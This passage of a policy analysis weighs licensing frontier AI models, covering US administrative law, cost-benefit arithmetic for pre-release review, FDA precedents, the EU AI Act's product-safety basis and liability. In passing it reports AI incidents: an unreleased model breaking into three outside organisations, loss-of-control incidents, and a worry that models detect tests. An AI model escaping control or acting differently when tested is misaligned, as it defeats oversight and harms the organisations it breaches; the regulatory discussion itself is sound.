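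Procedural safeguards can also help. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide within a short fixed period, that a court rule promptly, and that the censor rather than the exhibitor carry the burden of proof. For permits that don't depend on content, the Court has since required only clear standards and access to a court. If judges applied the stricter rule to model licences, the burden of proof would shift from the applicant to the government, and the licence would lose the feature that makes it most useful when evidence is thin.

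### Delegation and review by the courts

Congress can't set hazard levels for models that don't exist yet, so it would have to let an agency set them. The Constitution allows this if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since the 1930s, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it again upheld a broad delegation. A standard as vague as "adequate protection" would very probably meet this test.

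In the same decision, the Court accepted that a private company could help run a telephone subsidy because a federal agency kept control over the company. A MONITOR Act under which officials make the decisions with advice from private verifiers should therefore be legally safe. If a verifier's refusal were final, the developer could object that a private firm, possibly one that also works for its competitors, was exercising government power.

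Critics also often cite the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of great economic and political importance. This is a weak argument against an explicit licensing statute, which would give that permission, but a much stronger one against the Commerce Department's use of export law to take Anthropic's models offline.

The details of a licensing law would cause more trouble than the broad legal doctrines. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress left "frontier model" or "release" unclear, a court could decide that the licence did not cover internal use or a small update. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the rulemaking authority in the July FRONTIER Act as "narrow". Narrow powers are easier to defend,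 but they may leave a regulator with no rule for an unforeseen danger and no authority to write one.

Courts still defer fairly readily to agencies on technical judgements. They ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision. In a 1983 nuclear case, the Supreme Court wrote that judges should be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), it unanimously sided with the FDA over flavoured e-cigarettes, another product that needs approval before sale. The applicants had argued that the FDA changed its requirements after they applied. An AI regulator would often face this complaint, because its tests would have to change with every generation of models.

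In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through its own judges, because the accused has a right to a jury. A licensing agency that wanted to fine a developer for releasing a model without approval would therefore be legally safer asking a federal court to impose the fine. Going to court is slower, but the agency could still refuse or suspend a licence in the meantime.

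A licensing law might give developers broader grounds to challenge decisions in court. The export law that the Commerce Department used in June is exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. A company that receives a letter can therefore raise constitutional objections or argue that the department exceeded its powers, but it can't bring an ordinary claim that the decision was unreasonable. A licensing statute without such an exemption would allow that claim. Unless Congress also limited the export power, the department could approve Heron 2 under the licensing statute in March and still use the export law to take it offline in April.

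## Whether approval before release is worth its costs

A licensing requirement delays every model in order to stop a few dangerous ones. In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, much as the FDA requires of medicines. Daniel Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls this the wrong response to a legitimate concern in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). Sexton, writing for Third Way in August, argued for compulsory vetting that would keep models that fail off the market. Both want Congress to give CAISI more money for testing, but they disagree about how much harm a compulsory review would prevent and how serious its drawbacks would be.

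### The arithmetic

Let p be the chance that a model is still dangerous after its developer's own tests, s the chance that a review catches a dangerous model, and H the harm that catching it avoids. On the cost side, d is the delay in days, b the benefit lost per day, f the chance that officials refuse a safe model, and B the value lost when they do. Review pays when

p·s·H > d·b + (1 − p)·f·B

In an invented example, Heron 2 has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the review catches 60 percent of dangerous models, and catching one avoids $50 billion of harm. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.6 × $50 billion, or $300 million. The review takes 30 days at $5 million a day, which costs $150 million. Officials also refuse 5 percent of safe models, at a loss of $1 billion each, which adds about $50 million to the expected cost. The expected gain of $300 million therefore exceeds the expected cost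 of about $200 million.

The result changes easily:

| What changes | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 million | $200 million | Yes |
| Review catches only 30% of dangerous models | $150 million | $200 million | No |
| Review takes 60 days | $300 million | $350 million | No |
| Officials refuse 15% of safe models | $300 million | $300 million | About even |
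| The chance of danger is 0.5% | $150 million | $200 million | No |
| One dangerous model in 100 would do $10 trillion of harm | $900 million | $200 million | Yes, easily |

If the other figures stay the same, a review has to catch about 40 percent of dangerous models for its benefits to cover its costs. Testers may not catch that many if they have only three weeks and don't think to test in Portuguese.

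If five developers each submit four models a year, officials would catch a dangerous model about once every eight years and refuse a safe one about once a year. The review would still be worth having on these figures, but people would notice the refusals and delays far more often than the benefit, so the agency would find it hard to defend its budget.

The formula also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $500 million. Most people would pay more than that to avoid the gamble, especially if the harm could not be undone. Delays are temporary, and a company can fix a refused model and apply again, but nobody can recall published weights or an engineered virus. The formula also leaves out how developers would prepare for the review. If more careful work cut the chance of danger from 1 to 0.8 percent before officials saw the model, review would reduce the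 expected harm by $340 million instead of $300 million.

Early release can prevent harm too. Suppose Heron 2 helps hospitals and banks find flaws in their software, preventing $10 million of damage a day. Each day of delay then costs $15 million and the total cost rises to about $500 million, so the review costs more than it saves.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject using cost-benefit analysis for this decision. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Neither method works for AI catastrophes, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a licence restricts people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable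 people reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify that restriction.

They are right that the 1 percent above has no real basis. But a government that decides against review is also betting that p is low. Under the formula, with the other figures unchanged, review is worthwhile if more than about one model in 150 is dangerous. People can argue about whether the share is above that threshold without agreeing on an exact number.

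### What happened with drugs and medical devices

Economists have studied approval most closely in medicine, where rules have changed over time and differ between countries.

Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return tries to decide on their applications by set deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used data on sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the effects of the faster decisions. It found that earlier access to new drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. At most 56,000 years were lost, even if one blames the faster reviews for every later safety withdrawal and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $16.6 billion.

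The lesson about funding applies quite well to AI. In the Heron 2 example, cutting the review from 30 days to 15 would save $75 million on a single model, five times CAISI's yearly budget. The balance between lives saved by review and lives lost to delay applies much less well. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the FDA can limit the damage by withdrawing it, but a dangerous model could harm millions of people who never used it.

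Deadlines can make approval less reliable. The 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, covered 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14 percent of the 97 drugs approved within two months of the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the rest. The exact ratio is uncertain because these percentages represent only roughly 14 and 7 drugs. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), a later account of the research, reports a somewhat smaller difference, with drugs approved in the rush before the deadline three times as likely to be withdrawn. It also reports that approvals were 3.4 times as likely in those two months as at other times during review.

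This was not an experiment, and difficult cases may simply take until the deadline, though the researchers tried to rule out such explanations. The finding probably carries over to AI, because it concerns officials under time pressure rather than anything specific to drugs. It means a tighter deadline can lower s as well as d.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared coronary stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open, in American and European hospitals from 2004 to 2013. Both regions required evidence of safety, but the United States also required evidence that a stent worked well, which usually meant a large trial. European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier. But researchers had published a trial for only 20 percent of the stents sold only in Europe,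 compared with 85 percent of those approved in the United States.

European hospitals used a stent more, and more steadily, while an American trial of it was under way. Stents without such trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town infer that doctors valued what the trials taught them. In their model, the total benefit to patients and manufacturers was highest when trials ran 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required, which is statistically indistinguishable from US practice at the time.

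This apparently strong support for approval depends on how much people learn from a trial. When Grennan and Town assumed that trials were only a fifth as precise, the best amount of extra testing fell to a month or less. Tests for rare AI catastrophes are probably closer to that case. When they instead assumed that doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, extra testing before sale became unnecessary and the total benefit rose by up to 18 percent. In practice, doctors learned far less from ordinary use of stents because nobody systematically linked the stents to patients' results, whereas an AI developer can log every conversation. For ordinary failures, this favours releasing a model in stages and watching it closely, but that doesn't help with a catastrophe, because the harm happens before anyone can learn from it.

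Grennan and Town also couldn't test what happens without a safety standard, because both regions had one. In a summary for LSE Business Review, they advise care in applying their results elsewhere. Time scales in AI are certainly different, since a developer with a major release every three months would go through five generations of models during a 16-month trial.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates how strict a drug approval test should be. In drug trials, statisticians usually accept a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. The paper uses American data on the burden of each disease to find the threshold that minimises the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting useful ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly all patients with the advanced form, the best threshold was 27.9 percent. For prostate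 cancer it was 1.2 percent, stricter than the usual 2.5 percent.

Nobody can calculate such thresholds for AI models, because AI has no equivalent of the disease data. But a single pass mark would still be too strict for some frontier models and too lax for others. A regulator should accept a higher risk of mistaken approval for a model that could at worst produce bad code than for one that can design pathogens.

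### Small developers and the regulator's independence

OpenAI's early support for licensing made it easy to suspect that large companies wanted to use it to keep out small ones. But large companies were not its only supporters. *Certified Safe* quotes Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, telling the Senate that "we need a licensing regime".

There is good evidence that approval keeps firms out. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved established types of device, such as soft contact lenses, from its strictest class to a moderate one. Approval costs a firm an average of about $75 million in the strictest class and $24 million in the moderate one. Relative to similar devices whose class didn't change, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 percent after the move, and the number of firms entering the field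 for the first time rose by 600 percent. Small, inexperienced firms gained most. Serious accidents did not increase significantly.

Matthew Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, points out some weaknesses in Rogers's study. New devices had been arriving only once every two years, so a large percentage increase means about two more a year. The devices the FDA chose to downgrade were also unlike most others in the strictest class. Rogers found that serious accidents fell for devices moved from the moderate class to the lowest, but Fiedler warns that the rules for reporting accidents changed in the 1990s, at about the time of many of the moves.

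The effect on market entry probably applies to AI too, though less to developers at the frontier. At $2 per chip-hour, Heron's final training run cost about $50 million, so a review that cost the company $5 million would add a tenth to that. The same review could double the costs of a small company that distils a frontier model for $5 million. The finding on accidents does not apply to AI, because Rogers studied devices whose faults people already understood and warns that relaxing the rules too early can raise the risk. A licence limited to the most dangerous abilities, with the government paying for small firms' tests, would do less damage to competition. Less competition can itself be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread so widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

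A regulator can also come to favor the companies it regulates. In 2008 drug companies' fees paid for about half of the FDA's $680 million budget for reviewing new drugs, KFF Health News reports, and Congress tied renewal of those fees to whether the agency met its deadlines. An AI regulator funded this way would have a reason to approve models quickly. Congress could instead charge developers a fixed levy that doesn't depend on the speed or outcome of reviews, but the regulator would still have to find experts who aren't hoping to work for one of the five companies it regulates.

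Castro worries more about politicians than about industry. If companies had needed permission to release models, he argues, the government could have held up all of Anthropic's commercial releases during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Sexton draws the opposite conclusion from the same year, arguing that the government already has a veto, which it used against Anthropic in June without a systematic evaluation, and that a statute would make its decisions more predictable. He is probably right, provided that the licence replaces the government's export power instead of adding to it.

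### Protective tools, foreign models and open weights

Delaying release does particular harm when the model is a security tool. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that security researchers have for years had free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. Attackers had these programs too, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. Requiring a licence for such programs might have left everyone less safe.

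The older programs find flaws, but the frontier model GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened test network by itself, so an attacker now needs less skill to exploit the flaws it finds. Sexton proposes releasing models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. This removes much of the harm from delay for a large bank or power company. It does little for a small hospital outside the first tier, unless a security firm in that tier also protects the hospital.

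Castro's objection about foreign models is harder to answer. Other countries will go on producing frontier models, and anyone can download the open-weight ones, so American companies would bear the burden of a licence while criminals used other models. Castro also says that aircraft reviews in the United States take five to nine years. At $5 million a day, a five-year wait would cost about $9 billion. However, no one proposes a wait that long for AI, and the delays of 2026 lasted less than three weeks.

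Suppose that Heron 2 would help attackers for two years, but an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months. Stopping Heron 2 would then avoid only a quarter of the harm, $12.5 billion instead of $50 billion. The expected gain falls to $75 million, which is clearly less than review costs.

That calculation assumes that defenders waste the six months. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that AI capabilities spread quickly but criticises opponents of controls who end their argument there, since the danger remains. Toner calls the time before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to build defences. If hospitals and banks repaired enough software in those six months to halve the later harm, stopping Heron 2 would avoid about $31 billion in total. The expected gain would be about $190 million,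 nearly enough to cover the cost. So when there are open-weight competitors, the case for review depends mostly on how defenders use the time, and officials would have to tell them promptly what they had found.

### Approved models and unreleased ones

People may trust an approved model too much. In the Heron 2 example, a model has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous before the review and about a 1 in 240 chance after approval. This is a real improvement, but far from a guarantee of safety. If customers treated approval as a guarantee and dropped their own precautions, a dangerous model that slipped through could do more damage. If it did two and a half times as much, the review would prevent no harm on balance. Sexton himself writes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". A regulator could state this on the licence and list what it did not test, but few customers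 would read it.

Approval can make the developer careless too, if it protects it in court. When the FDA moved devices from its moderate class to its lowest, manufacturers lost a legal defence that approval had given them. Rogers found that serious accidents then fell, mainly among large firms, which have the most to lose in a lawsuit. Fiedler's doubts about the accident data apply here, but the result is still a good reason for Congress to leave licensed developers open to lawsuits.

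A licence for public release also does nothing to prevent harm during the months when only the developer uses the model. The September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation says companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. If a third of the expected harm from Heron 2 comes from internal use, a review before public release can prevent only the other two thirds. The expected gain falls from $300 million to $200 million, and the review just breaks even. A refusal might even lengthen the risky period, because the company would keep using the model while it worked on a fix.

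Reviewing models before internal use would close this gap, but it would be expensive. A delay at that stage would hold up the company's research as well as its sales, so b could be much higher than $5 million a day.

### Resilience instead of licensing

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Their main argument is that licensing relies on a single chokepoint. If someone steals the weights or finds a cheaper way to train a model, the protection is gone, and a society that relied on it will be badly prepared. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked tolerably because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think AI has no such bottleneck, so governments would have to keep tightening the controls, first on open-weight models and then perhaps on the movement of researchers.

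For cyberattacks, they propose using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and extending rewards for finding flaws beyond tech companies' products. For biological attacks, they would obstruct the later steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether the attacker used a licensed American model, a downloaded Chinese one or no AI.

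They accept some early checks, writing that voluntary government testing before release can give defenders time to prepare and that restrictions on access might help in the short run. A licence is different because it gives the government lasting control over what companies may publish. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader argument. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available and favour many kinds of defence, with resilience at the centre because it is the most neglected.

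The argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, where fixing a flaw protects a hospital against every attacker who would have used it. It is weaker for biological weapons, since screening DNA orders fails if one supplier doesn't take part, and weaker still for a model that escapes its developer's control. The argument also depends on governments building resilience, which they have mostly failed to do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government is not known for this. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

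Review may become less useful as defences improve. If better defences halved the harm from a dangerous model, the expected gain from reviewing Heron 2 would fall to $150 million, less than the review would cost. Congress could therefore set a licensing law to expire, perhaps after five years, and renew it only for abilities against which hospitals, power grids and public health agencies still have no good defence.

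## Which features depend on product-safety law

The EU put its duties for frontier models into a law otherwise modelled on its safety rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. That is why most of the duties start when a model reaches the market, and why the law provides for recalls even though it covers software. Another government could adopt most of these duties without copying EU product law.

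### How a product reaches the EU market

Most EU product-safety law follows a common scheme called the New Legislative Framework, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act as a module within it. Under this scheme, a statute sets only broad requirements, for example that a toy must not choke a small child. Experts at European standards organisations write the details, such as the smallest part a toy may have. Once the Commission publishes a reference to their standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a product made to it meets the legal requirements it covers. A maker may use another method but then has to prove compliance without that presumption.

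The next step is the conformity assessment, which many makers carry out themselves. For riskier products, a notified body (a testing organisation that a national government has approved) checks the product or the maker's quality controls. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the maker's statement that the product complies with EU law. A product with the mark can be sold in all 27 member states, and none of them may require its own test.

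The credit-scoring system that the Lisbon bank built on Heron will have to go through these steps once the high-risk rules apply. The bank will assess the system itself, because the *EU AI Act* (2024) never requires a notified body for credit scoring. Among stand-alone uses, only biometric systems can need a notified body, mainly when the maker has not fully applied harmonised standards.

National market surveillance authorities check products after they go on sale. Suppose a software firm sells a credit-scoring system across Europe, and the Portuguese authority finds that it breaks the Act. The firm gets at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the firm does nothing, the authority can ban the system in Portugal and notify the other countries, which have three months to object. If no country objects, the ban counts as justified and the others must act against the system too.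 If one objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether the ban is justified. An authority can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act if it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

### What Article 114 allows

The EU can act only where its treaties give it a power, and they give it no general power to protect people from dangerous technology. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. If each of the 27 countries required its own €500,000 safety test of Heron, the developer would pay €13.5 million to sell in all of them, compared with €500,000 for a single common test. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, and the Digital Omnibus rests on it alone. The article also requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when it proposes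 such rules.

The EU's Court of Justice checks whether a law serves the market. In 2000 it annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising, partly because banning adverts on posters, parasols and ashtrays did not help trade. But lawmakers need only show that differences between national rules obstruct trade or distort competition, or probably will. They can then choose the common rule on public-health grounds. In 2004 the Court upheld a ban on snus, a tobacco placed under the lip, that applied everywhere in the EU except Sweden. In 2014 it accepted Article 114 as a legal basis for an EU agency's power to prohibit short selling, a bet on falling share prices, in an emergency.

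### High-risk systems and models compared

The AI Act applies nearly the whole product scheme to high-risk systems, but only parts of it to general-purpose models.

| Feature | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Broad requirements in the statute | Yes | Yes, with more for models with systemic risk |
| Detailed rules | Harmonised standards | The Code of Practice, until standards exist |
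| Presumption of conformity | Yes, for following the standards | Not for following the Code; yes for any future standards |
| Conformity assessment | Yes, by the maker or a notified body | No |
| Declaration of conformity and CE mark | Yes | No |
| What starts the duties | Placing on the market or first use | Mostly placing on the market |
| Technical documentation | Yes | Yes, except for some open-weight models |
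| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Public list | An EU database, for most stand-alone systems | A list of models with systemic risk |
| Supervisor | Mostly national authorities | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Withdrawal and recall | Yes | Yes, at the Commission's request |

The market trigger had to be read broadly to cover a model like Heron, which, unlike a toy, stays with its developer while customers send it requests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines count access through an API as placing a model on the market. Otherwise the duties might have covered only models that customers can download.

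The Code of Practice gives developers less legal security than a harmonised standard would. In the Omnibus, the European Union confirmed that codes create no presumption of conformity and removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity by a formal act. If the AI Office thinks that Heron's developer followed the Code but still handled a systemic risk badly, it can pursue the case without first having to rebut such a presumption.

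A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who has to keep the model's technical documentation for ten years. This duty is borrowed from product law and applies whether or not the developer has signed the Code. Qualifying open-weight models without systemic risk are exempt. For most American models, a representative in Europe should therefore have the documentation even if the developer loses interest in it.

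### Permission before sale under Article 114

Article 114 does not limit the EU to self-assessment. The EU's 2001 directive on medicines is based on the same article, under its earlier number, and prohibits selling a medicine without authorisation. For many new drugs, the company applies to the European Medicines Agency, whose experts normally have up to 210 days to assess the file, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The Commission then decides, and its approval is valid throughout the EU.

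Cars also need permission, under a 2018 regulation based on Article 114. The maker submits a type of car to the authority of one member state, a designated laboratory tests it, and the resulting type approval lets the maker sell the car throughout the EU. Makers can choose the country, which gives the authorities a reason to be lenient. Volkswagen sold millions of approved diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. After the scandal broke in 2015, the EU gave the Commission power to test cars itself and to fine makers up to €30,000 per car. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with models that detect tests, and would also need to keep checking after approval.

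The medicines procedure looks like the better pattern for frontier models because developers couldn't choose to apply in a lenient country. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, so the same institution could examine the model and make the decision.

The AI Act already requires official approval for some AI systems. If Heron's developer built a face-recognition system on Heron and the Act required an outside assessment, the Commission would normally be responsible for that assessment under the Omnibus. When such a system is meant for immigration authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. These checks cover a system with a stated use, not the model it is built on.

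To defend a licence for frontier models in court, EU lawmakers would still need evidence that national rules were diverging or likely to diverge, and judges would ask whether a milder measure could achieve the same protection. A licence to train a model is harder to connect to the market, because there is nothing to sell yet. But the EU's Court of Justice has been fairly flexible about this connection. In 2009 it accepted the treaty's internal-market article as the basis for a law making phone companies store call records for the police, because the law regulated how those companies did business. It struck the law down five years later for violating privacy. So the treaty probably allows a licence, and the EU's decision to let developers assess their own models was a political choice.

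### The same duties on other legal foundations

The table shows which of the main features could appear in three other kinds of law: export control, national control of online content, and the general powers of an American state. "Yes" means that such a law could contain the feature, even if none currently does.

| Feature | Export control | Control of online content | A US state's general powers | Needs the product basis? |
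|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start when a model enters the market | No, when it goes abroad or to a foreigner | No, when a service opens to the public | Yes, or earlier | No, but other laws often use another trigger |
| Risk assessment and documentation | Yes, as conditions of a licence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside testing | Yes, as a condition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standards with a presumption of conformity | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
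| Incident reports | Yes, as a condition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Withdrawal | Only from foreign users | Only from public services | Yes, within the state | No, but its reach changes |
| One mark that opens many countries' markets | No | No | No | Yes |
| One country's ban that others must follow | No | No | No | Yes |

Export control mainly governs who receives a model. The Commerce Department could demand test results before granting Heron 2 an export licence, and incident reports afterwards. A developer that served only Americans would have no obligations to the department, even if some of those Americans were planning cyberattacks. Export control is also a poor basis for requiring public summaries, because an agency that worries about foreign intelligence services will usually want companies to publish less. In the EU, export controls rest on the treaty's trade powers, and national authorities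 issue the licences, so European developers would deal with a different set of officials.

Content law can impose demanding duties. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, reduce them and pay for a yearly independent audit. Where an AI system is built into such a platform, the Omnibus makes those assessments and audits the starting point for supervision. But these duties depend on the size of the audience. If Heron 2's developer sells it only to twelve banks, there is no public audience to protect, and a content law would not cover the model however good it is at hacking. China's filing system has a similar gap.

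An American state has the broadest choice of which event triggers an obligation. It may protect its residents' health and safety without showing that a law helps trade, so California could require a risk assessment before training begins. Congress can override state law, and courts strike down state laws that discriminate against other states' businesses. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pigs are raised in other states. By the same reasoning, California could probably set conditions on selling a model trained in Texas, but it couldn't make Texas accept a Californian certificate.

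Any legislature can create a presumption of conformity like the one in EU law, and Britain has its own. According to *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025), British rules give the presumption only to goods that carry the British mark and follow standards designated by Britain. A product that relies on the CE mark gets no presumption under those rules for following a European harmonised standard. Britain therefore accepts the European mark on some goods but decides for itself what following a standard proves. A state could likewise presume that a developer has tested properly if it followed a method published by CAISI.

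One government acting alone can't copy the arrangement between countries in which one assessment opens every market and one country's ban can spread to all of them. That arrangement needs a law that binds the whole market. In the EU that law rests on Article 114, and in the United States Congress could use its power over interstate commerce. Few of the arrangement's usual mechanisms apply to general-purpose models anyway, since these models carry no CE mark and have a single supervisor. Most of what the AI Act requires of Heron's developer came with product law but doesn't depend on it.

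### Where the product scheme fits badly

A product normally has an intended purpose, and the AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose, but a frontier model has no intended purpose. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that powerful general-purpose models therefore risked falling outside the scheme, so lawmakers had to add new provisions while the bill was under way.

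The chapter on models partly answers this objection by assessing models by their capabilities and systemic risks instead of an intended purpose. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse. This leaves an awkward division of work, because only the bank knows how it uses Heron and only the developer knows how the model works. The objection is much stronger against a CE mark for models, which the EU didn't create, than against regulating models under Article 114.

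Others object that standards bodies end up deciding questions of rights. Older product laws in this scheme mostly protect health and safety, while the AI Act also covers fundamental rights. Suppose that, among applicants equally able to repay, the Lisbon bank's system approves 60 percent of people born in Portugal and 51 percent of immigrants, a ratio of 0.85. The system would pass a standard that accepted any ratio above 0.8, a rule of thumb from American employment law, but fail one that required 0.9. An engineer can calculate the ratio but has no special authority to say which threshold is fair. Private committees write European standards, and companies send many of the members.

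Defenders can point to several safeguards. The Act requires a balanced representation of interests in standard-setting, and authorities can act against a system that meets the standard but still endangers rights. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to several harmonised standards on toys, because such standards form part of EU law, so outsiders should at least be able to read what the committees chose. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if a standard neglects fundamental rights, but only if no reference to a harmonised standard on the subject has appeared in the Official Journal and none is likely to appear soon. It therefore has to notice the problem before it publishes the reference. It would be better for legislators to settle the hardest questions, such as what difference in approval rates is acceptable, and leave the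 measurement methods to the engineers.

Standards also arrived too late, which the European Union gave as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The EU could have kept the original dates, since the requirements are in the statute and a standard only makes compliance easier to prove, but it judged that doing so would cost companies too much. The duties for general-purpose models started on time, helped by a Code published only weeks earlier. For technology that changes this quickly, the Code's speed seems worth losing the presumption of conformity that standards provide.

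Internal use is the most serious gap for frontier models. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Yet it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that stem from "development". One can reconcile the two by reading the Act to require a developer to assess development risks retrospectively once it sells the model, but that reading does little about a model it never sells.

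The AI Office is now testing how far the Act extends. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report of 14 October, says that the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face intrusion and about an Anthropic model that broke into three outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and that formal investigations could open that month.

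As with the Code's reporting rules, the Commission's case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased prototype. For the prototype, the Commission could argue that a test becomes a test in real-world conditions when it reaches another company's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a way of gathering data on a system's intended purpose, and nobody intended the escape. If the Commission loses on this point, the EU could probably amend the Act under Article 114 to extend the duties to internal use, at least for companies that also sell models in Europe.

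### When a missed duty leads to damages

The AI Act's fines go to public budgets, so victims have to seek compensation elsewhere. From 9 December 2026, they can use stronger rules under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Its definition of a product includes software, and its preamble counts AI systems as software, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* shows. Products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive.

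A victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive helps in three ways that matter for AI:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that the victim suffered.
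- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company may rebut each presumption.

Suppose Heron goes on sale in 2027 with the Portuguese flaw. Criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers lasting injury because her doctors can't see her scans. She sues Heron's developer, and the court orders the developer to hand over its test records, which show that nobody tried requests in Portuguese. She argues that this omission breached the AI Act's duty to test the model against attack, so the court should presume a defect. The criminals' part in the harm doesn't reduce what the developer owes her.

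The developer would have two good answers. It could say that the duties on systemic risk were meant to protect society from large-scale harm, not to protect individual patients, and that the Act doesn't require tests in any particular language. If it had promised such tests under the Code, breaking the promise would help her case, but the Code is voluntary and so is hardly a "mandatory" requirement. No court has decided these questions. The link is more direct for AI in a medical device, where the Act's accuracy requirements clearly protect patients. But the Omnibus postponed those requirements until August 2028, which also delays the help they would give victims.

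A developer that keeps control of its model stays responsible for longer. A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the cause was an update under its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. Heron's developer would therefore have to keep fixing a hosted model. It could still argue that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the flaw, unless the country has removed that defence. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect a university that publishes weights but probably not a company that does so to win customers.

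The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. The hospital couldn't claim for damage to equipment it uses only for its work. The woman in Lisbon whose loan application failed because Heron miscounted her salary couldn't claim either, because her loss was only financial. The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk largely to protect people like her, but a breach of the Act's duties gives her no claim under this directive. She would have to rely on other law, such as data protection or discrimination law.

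Member states also have to write the directive into national law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new rules cover apps and AI from 9 December. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A victim generally can't invoke an EU directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian patient may for a while have a weaker claim than a German one over the same model.

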